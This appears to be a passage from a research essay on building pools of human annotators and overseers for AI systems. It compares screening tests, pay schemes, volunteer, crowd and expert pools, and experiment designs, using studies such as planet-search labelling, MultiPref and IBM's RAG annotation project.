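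The screening produced a group of workers who saw the task in the same way, but it is unclear whether that was the right way. When Zhang and colleagues compared a sample of the ratings with expert judgments, the correlation for the approved workers was 0.03. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. The experts are also an imperfect standard. When three researchers did the original trial task, they agreed with each other less than the best pairs of approved workers did.

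Attention check results support even narrower conclusions. In Hauser and Schwarz (2016), *Attentive Turkers*, Mechanical Turk workers passed such checks more often than college students did. Hauser and Schwarz had expected this because the workers learn from experience. Someone who has seen many attention checks can spot one without reading the rest of the page carefully, so failing a check is stronger evidence of carelessness than passing is of care. In Zhang and colleagues' test, excluding those who failed raised average agreement from 0.25 to 0.41.

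Since no short test predicts routine effort well, an organiser can admit people on an easy test and keep checking their work. Nangia and colleagues did this with the workers who validated their questions. They admitted anyone who got at least three of five test questions right, and 120 of 200 people passed. Afterwards, one item in ten was a gold question with a bonus attached. Workers lost access if their accuracy on these fell below 50 percent, and only seven did. The 50 percent threshold would have missed many mediocre workers, but it could remove those who had stopped trying.

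### Admitting people who agree with the researchers

Preference data often has no answer key except somebody's opinion. OpenAI had this problem when it hired contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI to train InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human comparisons. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers wanted people who would notice sensitive content, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and deal with it well. They labelled examples themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them on what was sensitive. They also compared the candidates' rankings of AI answers with their own, and had candidates write answers to sensitive questions. They aimed for about 75 percent agreement but did not apply this target rigidly.

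Meta used a longer process to screen annotators for its Llama 2 models, with four tests (*Llama 2* (2023)). The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions, and annotators needed to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 percent of the answers. The third had 31 questions with AI answers that team members had already graded and ranked, and an annotator's preferences had to match the team's on more than 26. In the fourth, annotators wrote their own answers, which the team marked by hand.

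Misapplying written criteria is a mistake, but a careful person may disagree with the team's preferences just because they like a different kind of answer.

A small difference in taste can have a large effect on who passes a screening test. Suppose that 80 percent of applicants broadly share the team's taste and agree with it on 90 percent of questions, while the other 20 percent are just as careful but agree on 80 percent. If applicants must match the team's answers on at least 27 of 31 questions, 81 percent of the first group pass and 23 percent of the second. The second group then makes up under 7 percent of the pool, down from 20 percent of applicants. As with pay for agreement, the company may mistake the resulting consensus for better work.

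These percentages are invented, and the loss in a real pool depends on how closely disagreement with the team correlates with culture, politics or anything else that matters for the model. A developer could measure the loss by giving every applicant a short opinion survey that does not affect admission, then comparing the answers of those who passed with the answers of those who failed. The comparison should include only applicants who did well on factual questions, so that the developer does not mistake carelessness for dissent.

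A better test would also reduce the loss. Meta collected answers from several team members. If team members disagree on a question, an applicant's answer to it reflects taste more than care. Leaving out such questions would help, but a team of similar people may all agree on something that many users would dispute. People from outside the team could answer the questions too, to check for this. Training needs the same caution, because annotators who learn to give the researchers' preferred answers stop reporting their own, even though no one has been rejected.

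Companies used to publish more about this. *Decoding Alignment* examined the documents for six series of AI models from five companies, including 2025 releases. It found limited information on how the companies selected and trained annotators, or on how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. It also criticises recent documents for not disclosing how human feedback was collected. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether today's models learned from people who had to pass an agreement test. Fortune's account of hiring at Mercor also doesn't show whether the company's AI interviews select people who later judge well.

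### When an AI system can pass the test

All of these screens depend on applicants answering the questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues also had several AI models rate the sample of summaries, and GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' judgments, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96. The correlation for each of the three groups of crowd workers was 0.10 or less. An applicant who had pasted the questions into GPT-4 would probably have agreed with the experts more than anyone who did the work honestly. Models are far stronger now, so a test of agreement with experts may admit people because of the model they used.

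Workers who use AI systems can easily avoid several of the warning signs that these studies relied on. Kazai and colleagues caught people who worked too fast, but someone with an AI system's answer can wait a minute before submitting it. Nangia and colleagues found that about 48 percent of the explanations in a sample were duplicates or near-duplicates, mostly empty phrases that would fit any question, and over half of these were in poor English. A language model writes fluent, specific explanations. It can also pass attention checks that consist of a plain written instruction, because it is designed to follow such instructions.

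Agreement between annotators becomes misleading when some of them copy from the same model. Suppose honest annotators match each other on 60 percent of comparisons, and 40 percent of the pool then start copying from one model. Two copiers always match, and all other pairs still match 60 percent of the time, so average agreement rises to 66 percent. An organiser who pays for agreement, or dismisses people who often disagree, will favour the copiers. The developer then pays human rates for the model's judgments, which it could have bought directly for much less.

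Bonuses for working independently are at best a partial remedy. In Holstein and colleagues' 2025 experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions outright but often submitted the AI system's answer anyway. The researchers had supplied the AI system and could see when people used it. A developer whose annotators work at home with a second screen has no such record, and even the kind of monitoring software Mercor requires covers only the computer it runs on.

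A live interview in which applicants defend their judgments is harder to fake, but it takes up experts' time and is hard to repeat every week. It may make more sense to let applicants use AI and test whether they add anything to it. The organiser would show them AI judgments, some with errors that current models miss, and score their corrections. To identify experts, the test should use errors that take expertise to find, like the mistakes about reporting rules that participants mostly missed in Beck and colleagues' emissions task. It should also include about as many errors as the real work does, or score missed errors and false alarms separately, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything. The test would need new questions with each generation of models, since applicants could use a newer model to find the errors that an older one missed.

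## Comparisons of paid, volunteer, expert and crowd pools

Researchers have compared volunteers with paid workers, one crowd platform with another, and experts with laypeople. In nearly every comparison, something besides the people and the pay also differed. The studies also lack a group of people who joined for one pool's reward and then worked for the other's, so they can't show how much of the difference between pools comes from recruitment and how much from incentives.

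### Volunteers and paid workers searching for planets

In *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) gave paid workers on Mechanical Turk some of the same graphs that volunteers had been searching for signs of planets on the Planet Hunters website since December 2010. The graphs came from the Kepler space telescope, which measured the brightness of more than 160,000 stars about every half hour. When a planet passes in front of its star, the graph shows a dip in brightness that lasts some hours.

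The right answers were known because the Planet Hunters team had added artificial dips to real data. Mao and colleagues used 250 graphs with up to six artificial dips each and 750 with none. They scored people on precision (the share of their marks that fell on a real or artificial dip) and recall (the share of dips they marked). Someone who marks everything suspicious tends to have high recall and low precision.

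The researchers randomly assigned each worker to earn money per mark, per graph or per minute. No payment depended on accuracy. To limit abuse, workers had to spend at least five seconds on a graph, could make at most eight marks on it, and lost their place after three minutes of inactivity. They could stop whenever they liked, and could work for up to one hour or 200 graphs.

In a pilot, the researchers set the rates so that anyone working like a volunteer would earn $4.80 an hour under all three schemes. But the paid workers were much faster, and those who earned money per mark also made many more marks. They averaged $10.99 an hour, and workers on online forums began comparing what they had made. The researchers then lowered the two piece rates and recruited 356 new workers, with these results:

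| Pool | Precision | Recall | Marks per graph | Seconds per graph | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.656 | 0.518 | 1.25 | 50 | none |
| 1.97 cents per mark | 0.635 | 0.485 | 1.90 | 28 | $4.80 |
| 3.31 cents per graph | 0.660 | 0.454 | 1.38 | 21 | $5.58 |
| 8 cents per minute | 0.713 | 0.497 | 1.35 | 35 | $4.80 |

Changing only the payment scheme moved precision from 0.635 to 0.713, a range that contains the volunteers' 0.656. Volunteers were more precise than workers paid per mark but less precise than workers paid per minute, so a researcher who tried only one of these schemes would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose. No scheme matched the volunteers' recall, although payment per minute came close. The harmonic mean of precision and recall was 0.59 for workers paid per minute and 0.58 for volunteers.

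Workers produced more of whatever they were paid for. Those paid per mark made 50% more marks than the volunteers but found fewer of the dips. Those paid per graph rushed. Those paid per minute did the best work of the three paid groups, at about 4.6 cents a graph instead of 3.3.

Because the assignment was random, the differences between the three paid groups come from the payment. These differences may include a retention effect as well as an incentive effect, since workers chose when to stop. The median session lasted 9 minutes with payment per mark and 18 minutes with payment per minute. In the exit survey, many people said they had stopped because they doubted the quality of their work, and some feared it would be rejected. If such people left sooner under some schemes than others, the averages reflect that too.

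The comparison with volunteers is much harder to interpret. Planet Hunters had its own tutorial and extra questions in its interface, which may explain some of the 50 seconds per graph. Mao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people behaved consistently across two ways of drawing the marks, so the interface may have mattered little to accuracy. But volunteers could also return as often as they liked, while each paid worker took part once, and nobody tested the effect of paying the volunteers.

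One result may reflect a difference between the people. Volunteers were less precise than workers paid per graph or per minute on the easiest dips, but more precise than workers paid per graph or per mark on the hardest. The volunteers included many people who visited once and a core of keen amateur astronomers, some of whom wrote their own software to analyse the data. The amateurs' experience could explain the volunteers' lead on the hardest dips, but the researchers did not score them separately.

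### Wetlands and professors

Volunteers had a much larger lead in a project by Healthy Gulf, a US environmental charity. The project asked people whether aerial photographs of the Louisiana coast showed a particular sign of wetland loss or restoration, such as shoreline erosion. Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues (2022) analysed the results in *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science*. On photographs from 2016, the volunteers' majority vote matched the experts' majority vote 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.4 percent for the Mechanical Turk workers' majority vote. Answering "no" to every question would have matched the experts 67.1 percent of the time.

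The volunteers had an unfair advantage because they had 48 votes per photograph and the workers had five. But when the researchers randomly sampled the volunteer votes to match the workers' number, the volunteers' accuracy fell only to 86.5 percent.

A second set of photographs, from 2008, adds little support for the result. Experts reviewed only the photographs on which volunteers and workers disagreed, and they sided with the volunteers 74.6 percent of the time. But "no" was the right answer for 75.9 percent of those photographs, so a group that was simply more inclined to say "no" could have done as well as the volunteers.

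The paid workers labelled 106 photographs each on average, compared with 65 for volunteers. When volunteers could see a counter of how many of the 387 photographs they had finished, they averaged 135. The workers were never shown the counter, because in early trials some had thought they were required to label all 387.

The payment may explain the workers' poor accuracy. Each worker received $1.30 regardless of how many photographs they labelled or how accurately, so they had no financial reason to look closely. There is also some evidence that recruitment contributed. A standard statistical method that gives less weight to unreliable voters raised the workers' accuracy on the 2016 photographs by 12.5 percentage points, which suggests that careless individuals caused many of the errors and that screening could have excluded them. But the same method lowered accuracy for the volunteers, and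 for the workers on the 2008 photographs. A lack of commitment to the charity doesn't seem to explain the workers' poor accuracy, since volunteers were equally accurate whether or not they belonged to Healthy Gulf.

The two groups also worked at different times. The volunteers did most of their work in 2021, while the workers who labelled the 2016 photographs did so in February 2022, and the website changed in between. Gandhi and colleagues therefore ran no significance tests and present their figures only as descriptive.

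In *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025) compared unpaid and paid contributors over the same period and with the same software. They run Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. For six weeks in 2023, they recorded edits by its ordinary visitors and by 115 paid workers they recruited on Prolific. They checked about 340 edits from each group by hand and found that 96 percent of the visitors' edits were correct, compared with 76 percent of the paid workers' edits.

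The gap between the visitors and the paid workers depended on the kind of fact. Both groups named the professor's university correctly 98 percent of the time. The visitors gave the correct year the professor had joined it 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the paid workers. For the professor's research area, the figures were 96 and 63 percent.

Task choice probably accounts for a good deal of this. The paid workers had to add a missing professor from a university chosen by the researchers and find six facts about that person. Visitors edited whatever they liked, and could skip a cell if they didn't know when a professor had arrived. The same problem arises when a developer compares chatbot users' voluntary ratings with the work of hired annotators, because users can choose to rate only the answers they feel sure about.

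Higher pay did not narrow the gap. Workers on tasks that paid $8, $12 and $16 an hour were right 79, 76 and 73 percent of the time, and the differences could easily be chance. Different people accepted each rate, so higher pay could in principle have attracted better workers but made them less careful. A simpler explanation is that it did neither. The pay was a flat rate, so the study doesn't show what a bonus for accuracy would have done. The survey that some participants answered suggests that the paid workers did worse because they knew less. Visitors rated their knowledge of computer science 3.8 out of 5 on average, while the averages for the paid groups were between 2.4 and 2.9. Some paid workers confused artificial intelligence with machine learning, which more care alone might not have prevented, though it might have reduced the number of degree fields they left blank.

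### Two platforms at the same rate

A comparison of two paid pools can hold pay constant. On the morning of 15 April 2022, researchers posted the same survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, paying $2 for about 15 minutes' work on both. They presented it as a trial of a dating app and did not require participants to have a minimum track record. OConnell, Bautista and colleagues (2025), in *Caution when Crowdsourcing*, later counted how many participants had given usable answers. To be counted, participants had to be aged 18 to 25, say they had taken the survey seriously, write sensible comments, give the same answer when an image appeared twice, and report a possible height and weight.

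On Mechanical Turk, 35 of 354 people (10 percent) passed every step, compared with 153 of 345 (44 percent) on Prolific. Including fees, each usable participant cost $33 on Mechanical Turk and $6.40 on Prolific. Part of the gap reflects eligibility rather than how careful participants were, because 125 of the Mechanical Turk participants gave an age outside the range, even though the researchers had paid extra for an age filter. Among those with the right age, 15 percent passed the remaining steps, still about a third of Prolific's rate.

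Pay is unlikely to explain the gap. The $8 hourly rate was the lowest Prolific allows, while Mechanical Turk's minimum is one cent per task, so the offer was if anything more generous by the standards of Mechanical Turk, which did worse. The gap therefore looks like a recruitment effect, if recruitment includes a platform's checks on its members. OConnell and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Douglas and colleagues in which CloudResearch, which recruits from Mechanical Turk and tries to improve on it, did about as well as Prolific. If so, Mechanical Turk has suitable workers too, but the organiser has to select them. Some other comparisons deserve less trust because Prolific funded two that favoured Prolific, and CloudResearch sponsored one that favoured CloudResearch.

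All these figures are about surveys, and passing such checks is weak evidence that someone would judge a difficult AI answer well.

Equal pay also isn't always an equal incentive. Haralabopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2019), in *Paid Crowdsourcing, Low Income Contributors, and Subjectivity*, repeated an emotion-labelling task with the same settings but admitted only workers from countries with a GDP above $30,000 per person. The first round of workers had labelled 1,555 groups of terms almost unanimously as "joy" or "none". The new workers did so for only 223 of them. The researchers explain the difference by saying that people in poorer countries come for the money and answer carelessly. But a few cents are worth more where incomes are low, so the incentive differed even though the payment was the same. The researchers had also picked these terms because the first answers were so lopsided,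 so a second round would probably have been more varied whoever did it. A developer who excluded poorer countries on this evidence would lose much of the world's range of views.

### Experts and laypeople judging AI output

Many of the best-known collections of AI feedback come from a single pool. Volunteers wrote and rated the OpenAssistant conversations. Visitors to public voting sites write the questions and vote on the answers. Paid participants from dozens of countries contributed to PRISM, a study of how preferences differ around the world. Contracted annotators scored answers for Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, and physicians wrote the grading criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice.

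These pools did different jobs on different material, so their results don't show which is best. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for datasets that could support a comparison and had to reject PRISM and HelpSteer2. PRISM has only one participant per conversation, so no two people rate the same item. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 gives combined scores without identifying the annotators.

MultiPref, which Jha used instead, has 10,461 comparisons of answers from six AI models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison on the same five-point scale. On 2,885 comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Even on these, the crowd and the experts gave different verdicts 23.6 percent of the time, counting ties, and chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time.

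The 9.2 percent could arise even if expertise had no effect. Suppose that all four annotators are equally skilled and each picks answer A 80 percent of the time. Both pairs will be unanimous on 46 percent of such items, and on 11 percent of those they will choose opposite winners. Real annotators are inconsistent enough for this to matter, since Jha found that the two experts disagreed on half of the comparisons. A fair test would compare the crowd–expert difference with the difference between two separate pairs of experts.

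Averages are less sensitive to this kind of chance. Replacing crowd labels with expert labels changed the models' win rates by at most 2.8 percentage points and left the ranking of the six models unchanged. Jha calculates that if ten models were spread evenly over the same range, the replacement would have an 86 percent chance of changing their ranking. The choice of pool therefore matters little when models differ widely in quality, but quite a lot when they are close.

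The three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowd's majority verdict 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts'. A company's AI judge may therefore look better when checked against crowd labels than against expert labels. Jha does not report what either pool earned, so these results cannot separate the effect of the experts' knowledge from the effect of their pay.

#### When the gap goes away

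Experts and laypeople differed far more about fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with training from a Master of Fine Arts programme and 516 other college-educated readers chose between passages by human writers and by AI models. When the models had only a prompt, the trained readers preferred the human passages six- to eightfold. The general readers chose the AI passages for writing quality in 50 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the model. The trained readers also agreed with each other much more about writing quality, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the general readers scored 0.08.

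Random clicking would explain the low agreement but not the general readers' clear overall preference for the AI's writing. They seem to have had different tastes from the experts, which is a recruitment effect. But readers who skim might also prefer smooth prose, and a bonus couldn't test this because there is no correct answer to pay for. The organiser could require a random half of the general readers to spend longer on each passage and see whether their verdicts moved towards the experts'.

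The gap between experts and lay readers then closed without any change in who was judging or why. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that after further training on high-quality books, both groups preferred the AI's passages and no longer differed significantly. The experts' judgments of writing quality shifted more than three times as far as the lay readers', possibly because the extra training removed the clichés and awkward phrasing by which experts had recognised the AI's work. A gap measured between two pools may therefore not hold for the next model.

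Calling one group "experts" can also hide differences in taste. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) tries to explain why studies of AI fiction reach opposite conclusions by grouping readers according to which features of a text predict their preferences. One of the two main groups is mostly lay readers, who favour accessible and linguistically rich writing. A developer building for these readers would be wrong to treat their disagreement with critics as error.

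#### Training and majority votes

Crowd workers' ratings can also be consistently off because nobody taught them the criteria. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd and expert ratings of how well messages express empathy. Agreement ranged from 0.10 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33, and the crowd workers saw more empathy than the experts did. The paper suggests that this may be because the crowd workers had no formal training in the frameworks the experts used. If that is right, the remedy is training rather than different people or more money, and comparing untrained workers with trained experts will exaggerate the recruitment effect.

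Results also depend on whether a study compares individuals or majorities. If three people are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six German speakers from Prolific who had passed a qualification test labelled TikTok comments for hate speech. An expert agreed with their majority label on 88.3 percent of a sample, and on 96.3 percent of the items where the workers were unanimous. The expert's chance-corrected agreement was 0.73 with the majority and 0.65 with individual workers.

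*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which also concerns labelling texts written by people, reports less favourable results for crowd workers. They agreed with the study's human coders consistently less than the coders agreed with each other. AI models agreed with the coders about as much as the coders did with each other. For work like this, the choice between crowd workers and experts may matter less to a developer than the choice between either group and a model.

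There is very little evidence on how the choice of pool affects a trained model. Jha did not train a reward model, but expects one to pick up the differences between crowd and expert labels because it learns from individual items rather than averages. Gandhi and colleagues mention that preliminary attempts to train models on the Mechanical Turk workers' wetland labels ran into difficulties, but give no figures.

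### What it would take to divide one gap

An IBM project shows how much information is missing even from a well-documented comparison. For *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) needed conversations to test AI systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. An annotator asks a question, looks for better passages than the system found, corrects the answer and continues the conversation. Harder conversations make a better test but require more searching and correcting.

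Seven annotators worked for IBM and earned an hourly wage. Another 40 worked for an outside annotation company and earned a fee per accepted conversation. Averages per conversation were as follows:

| | Pilot, outside | Pilot, IBM | Main phase, outside | Main phase, IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Corrected answers | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Searches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
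| Different passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

After review, 110 of the 127 IBM conversations from the main phase remained (87 percent), compared with 173 of the 251 outside ones (69 percent).

Much of the gap comes from conversation length. The IBM annotators found more than twice as many passages per conversation, but only about 30 percent more per question. This looks like an incentive effect, since a person paid per conversation gains nothing by continuing once it is long enough to pass.

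The IBM and outside annotators were similar in the pilot, and differences in their contact with the researchers or in their experience could explain why they diverged later just as well as pay could. After the pilot, the researchers told both groups to make the conversations harder. They met the IBM annotators and answered their questions directly, but sent the outside annotators revised slides and batches of feedback through an intermediary. Rosenthal and colleagues emphasise this difference in contact, while acknowledging that pay may have played a part. Experience may also have begun to matter only when the task became difficult. Five of the seven IBM annotators had at least five years' experience, whereas 16 of the 24 outside annotators who answered a survey had under three.

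To divide this gap, one would have to know:

- how the IBM annotators would have worked for a fee per accepted conversation, and the outside annotators for an hourly wage, with their contact with the researchers unchanged;
- how the outside annotators would have done with direct contact and their usual pay;
- what each group earned per hour in practice, since a low fee per conversation gives people more reason to rush;
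- how IBM and the outside company had found and chosen their annotators, to separate self-selection from screening;
- who left between the pilot and the main phase;
- whether reviewers knew which group had written a conversation.

Two groups of people, two kinds of pay and two kinds of contact make eight combinations, and the project observed two. Moving a random half of the outside annotators to an hourly wage for a few weeks would add a third and show how much the fee lowered quality. IBM could probably act on that result most easily.

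Instructions can have a large effect of their own. In *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated AI answers in 47 language varieties for qualities such as fluency and local tone. In a pilot on local tone in five languages, two ratings of the same answer were within one point of each other 75 percent of the time. The researchers then improved the questions, guidelines and software, and the figure rose to 84 percent, although in Italian it fell from 79 to 71. They had also introduced tests to exclude unreliable annotators, so screening may explain some of the improvement.

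### Which gaps suggest people and which suggest pay

The clearest incentive effects in these comparisons are the differences between the three paid groups in the planet search. Paid workers looked either more or less precise than volunteers, depending on how they were paid. Claims that volunteers do better or worse work than paid workers therefore warrant caution when the payment method is unknown.

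The evidence for recruitment effects is less direct. The gap between Mechanical Turk and Prolific appeared at the same rate of pay, the Drafty gap did not shrink when the rate of pay doubled, and general readers consistently leaned towards prose that trained readers disliked. Something other than effort seems to explain each result. The Drafty result is the least certain, because visitors could choose to edit only what they knew, and this could have produced much of their lead.

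The remaining comparisons don't show how much of the gap between pools comes from recruitment and how much from incentives. They include the volunteers' better recall in the planet search, the wetland labels, the IBM conversations and the crowd and expert verdicts in MultiPref. They can still help a developer who has to take a pool with its usual terms, instructions and software. But none of these studies included people like Healthy Gulf's volunteers working for pay, or a vendor's annotators moved to an hourly wage.

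## Designing a pool of human overseers

An oversight pool is a group of people who judge, check or correct the behaviour of AI systems. Anyone who sets one up has to divide a budget between rewarding its members and either selecting different people or training them. A pilot can show which use of the money is more promising.

### Finding out what limits quality

Ho and colleagues suggested a fixed-pay pilot that compares slow workers with fast ones, but comparing each person with themselves is safer. For example, 40 people could each answer 50 gold questions, and the software could block the answer button for two minutes on a random half of each person's questions. If people are right more often on the delayed questions, extra time helps. Assuming they are right about 75 percent of the time, 2,000 answers give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5.5-point improvement.

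The delays need to be random because people slow down when a question is hard. In the emissions task that Beck and colleagues set, participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. Time may have made no difference, or the extra time careful people took to reach correct answers may have been offset by the extra time confused people spent on wrong ones.

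Next, the organiser offers a random half of a larger group a bonus for accuracy, which should be big enough to matter and within reach of most careful people. Detecting a 5-point gain would take about 170 people, if their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points and each answers 50 gold questions. The two results together suggest where to spend money:

| Does extra time help? | Does the bonus help? | Likely explanation | Where to spend |
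|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | People could do better but had little reason to | Rewards |
| Yes | No | The bonus was too small or seemed out of reach | A required minimum time, or a better bonus |
| No | Yes | People used the same time better, for example by checking sources | Rewards |
| No | No | People lack knowledge, clear guidelines or good tools | Recruitment, training or tools |

Jain and colleagues ran the bonus part of this test on people checking facts in AI-written sentences. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent of their ratings right. On the sentences the AI system was least confident about, the bonus raised unaided accuracy by only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. Practice and majority voting were both associated with larger gains on the full set of sentences, so training or extra raters looked like better value.

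However, on the low-confidence sentences that the AI system got wrong, accuracy was 61.4 percent without the bonus and 67.1 percent with it. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.049) and is one of several comparisons, but these are the errors that an overseer is there to catch. An organiser should therefore score the AI system's mistakes separately, because an overall average can hide an improvement on them.

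When a bonus doesn't help, the pilot data can also show what else might. If some people do well on both halves of the gold questions and others do badly on both, a test could select the better ones. If nearly everyone misses the same questions, a stricter test for similar applicants will achieve little, and the organiser needs to train the overseers, give them better tools or recruit people with a different background.

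Some problems with tools are easy to fix. Half of Beck and colleagues' participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected an AI suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other participants and missed more of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was no lower, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Still, an overseer's form should make it as easy to report an error as to approve an answer.

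### Why averaging changes what is worth paying for

Many pools have several people judge the same answer and then average their scores. Each score differs from the right one by some error, which has variance s² across answers. Let c be the correlation between two people's errors on the same answer. The average of n people's scores then has an error variance of

c × s² + (1 − c) × s² / n

If s² = 1, c = 0.2 and n = 10, this is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28. With 100 people it is 0.208, and it cannot fall below 0.2. Adding people reduces the errors they make separately, such as skimming or clicking the wrong button, but not the errors they share, such as a common misunderstanding of tax law.

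Rewards and recruitment therefore change places in value once a pool averages its judgments. In this table, a bonus halves the separate errors, while training or different recruits halve the shared ones:

| | One annotator | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Separate errors halved | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors halved | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The bonus is worth four times as much as the training for a single annotator, but less than half as much for a panel of ten. In practice, a bonus may also reduce shared errors, for example if all the annotators were taking the same shortcut.

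Mixing pools can have the same effect as halving the shared errors. If five people come from each of two pools whose errors are unrelated, the error variance of their average is 0.18, lower than for 100 people from one pool. The benefit shrinks if the pools share blind spots. With a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of people from different pools, the variance is 0.23.

Raters often make the same errors. When Jain and colleagues took the majority verdict of five or six raters per sentence, accuracy rose from 75.1 to 80.6 percent. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90 percent of the time. In *The Compliance Gap*, a small 2026 study, ten volunteers read records of AI sessions and tried to tell genuine compliance with instructions from false or partial compliance. Their majority vote did not correctly identify any of the 15 compliant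 responses. The task was deliberately difficult, and more volunteers of the same kind would probably not have helped.

The formula also strengthens the familiar objection that paying people for agreeing with each other punishes honest dissent. Such a bonus could make the panel less accurate even if it made every annotator more accurate. Suppose it makes people more careful, which lowers s² from 1 to 0.8, but also leads them to guess what their colleagues will say, which raises c from 0.2 to 0.5. The error variance of ten people's average then rises from 0.28 to 0.44. Paying for accuracy on factual gold questions and for self-consistency avoids this, and the organiser can track c on the gold questions to see whether people are starting to make the same mistakes.

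### What selection and training cost

Suppose a qualification test costs $4 per applicant, including pay for the applicant's time, and one in five applicants passes. The test then costs $20 per person admitted, or 4 cents a label if each person provides 500 labels. A bonus of 10 cents a label would be worse value than the test unless it improved quality at least two and a half times as much.

Whether a selection test or a bonus is cheaper depends on how long people stay. If a test costs $20 per person and a bonus costs 10 cents a label, the two cost the same for someone who completes 200 labels. For someone who leaves after 100, the test costs 20 cents a label, twice as much as the bonus. A test therefore suits a lasting pool, while a bonus may be cheaper for a project that takes only a day.

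Selection gets expensive when the requirements are unusual. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) needed judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, and ended up with 68 from 650 candidates. At $4 a candidate, selection would cost $38 per judge, or about $2.90 for each of the 896 sessions the judges completed.

Training overseers can be expensive. For *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators described videos with an AI system's help. A new annotator typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90 percent accuracy on exams. Training was the project's largest cost and the main reason it stopped at about 4,000 videos. At $15 an hour for full-time work, it would cost roughly $3,900 to $7,800 a person. The project also promoted annotators to reviewer after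 three high-performing batches, or about 100 videos. Such a promotion rewards good work, selects reviewers based on their performance and gives trained people a reason to stay.

An organiser can also save expert time by letting an AI system handle the answers it is confident about. Jain and colleagues' system was right 87.7 percent of the time on its own. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the majority verdict of the raters was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the human verdicts for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, and showing the raters the evidence the system had found raised it to 91.3 percent. The sentences came from a chatbot of late 2023 and early 2024, so the raters' advantage may be smaller with current systems. This method never sends people the answers that a system gets wrong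 with confidence, so overseers should also check a random sample of the confident answers.

### A two-stage experiment for an oversight pool

The pilot shows how the present members respond to a bonus. It can't show whether advertising the bonus would attract better people, which takes a two-stage design. For an oversight pool, this could work as follows:

1. Build a panel of people who agree to hear about future work and to take part in research on pay.
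2. Send each person one of two advertisements, chosen at random. One offers a flat $30 an hour, and the other $24 plus up to $12 for accuracy.
3. Give all applicants the same test with the same pass mark, and pay everyone who passes the same fee for a first batch of work.
4. Draw lots again to decide who will work on which terms, and explain the terms to everyone, including people whose terms have not changed.
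5. Give everyone the same material with hidden gold questions. Reviewers who mark any other work should not know who was on which terms.

The explanation in the fourth step matters because people can't respond to terms they don't understand. In Rwanda, Leaver and colleagues held a half-day briefing in every school and informally tested whether the teachers on performance contracts had understood it.

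#### How many people it takes

A main effect compares half of the participants with the other half, for example everyone who saw one advertisement with everyone who saw the other. With N people in four equal groups and a standard deviation of σ between annotators, its standard error is 2σ/√N. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect with a 5 percent significance test, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If σ is 10 points, the number needed to detect a 3-point effect is

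N = (2.8 × 2 × 10 / 3)² ≈ 350

The interaction between recruitment and incentives is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice that of either main effect. Detecting a 3-point interaction therefore takes about 1,400 people, four times as many as detecting a 3-point main effect.

Many organisers will not be able to afford that, but they may not need to. If they only need to decide whether to pay a bonus to people who answered the flat-rate advertisement, 350 people in those two groups are enough.

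The 10-point standard deviation must include the chance variation in each person's score. If people's true accuracy alone has a standard deviation of 10 points and each person answers only 20 gold questions, detecting the main effect takes about 630 people instead of 350. With 100 questions each, it takes about 400. Adjusting for scores from the first batch can reduce the number of people needed to measure the incentive effect, by roughly half if those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones. This adjustment doesn't help with the recruitment effect, because the first batch already reflects who joined.

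These figures also assume that each person receives their own randomly chosen advertisement. If the advertisements vary only by region, the sample must be larger because people in the same region tend to resemble each other. With 25 recruits per region and a correlation of 0.05 between them, measuring the recruitment effect requires about 770 people from 31 regions. Leaver and colleagues, who had only 18 labour markets, used data without the true treatment assignments to choose the most precise method of analysis in advance. For the recruitment effect, the resulting confidence interval was a third narrower than with a simple regression. Achieving the same gain by adding people would have required more than doubling the sample.

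#### Surprise, consent and people who leave

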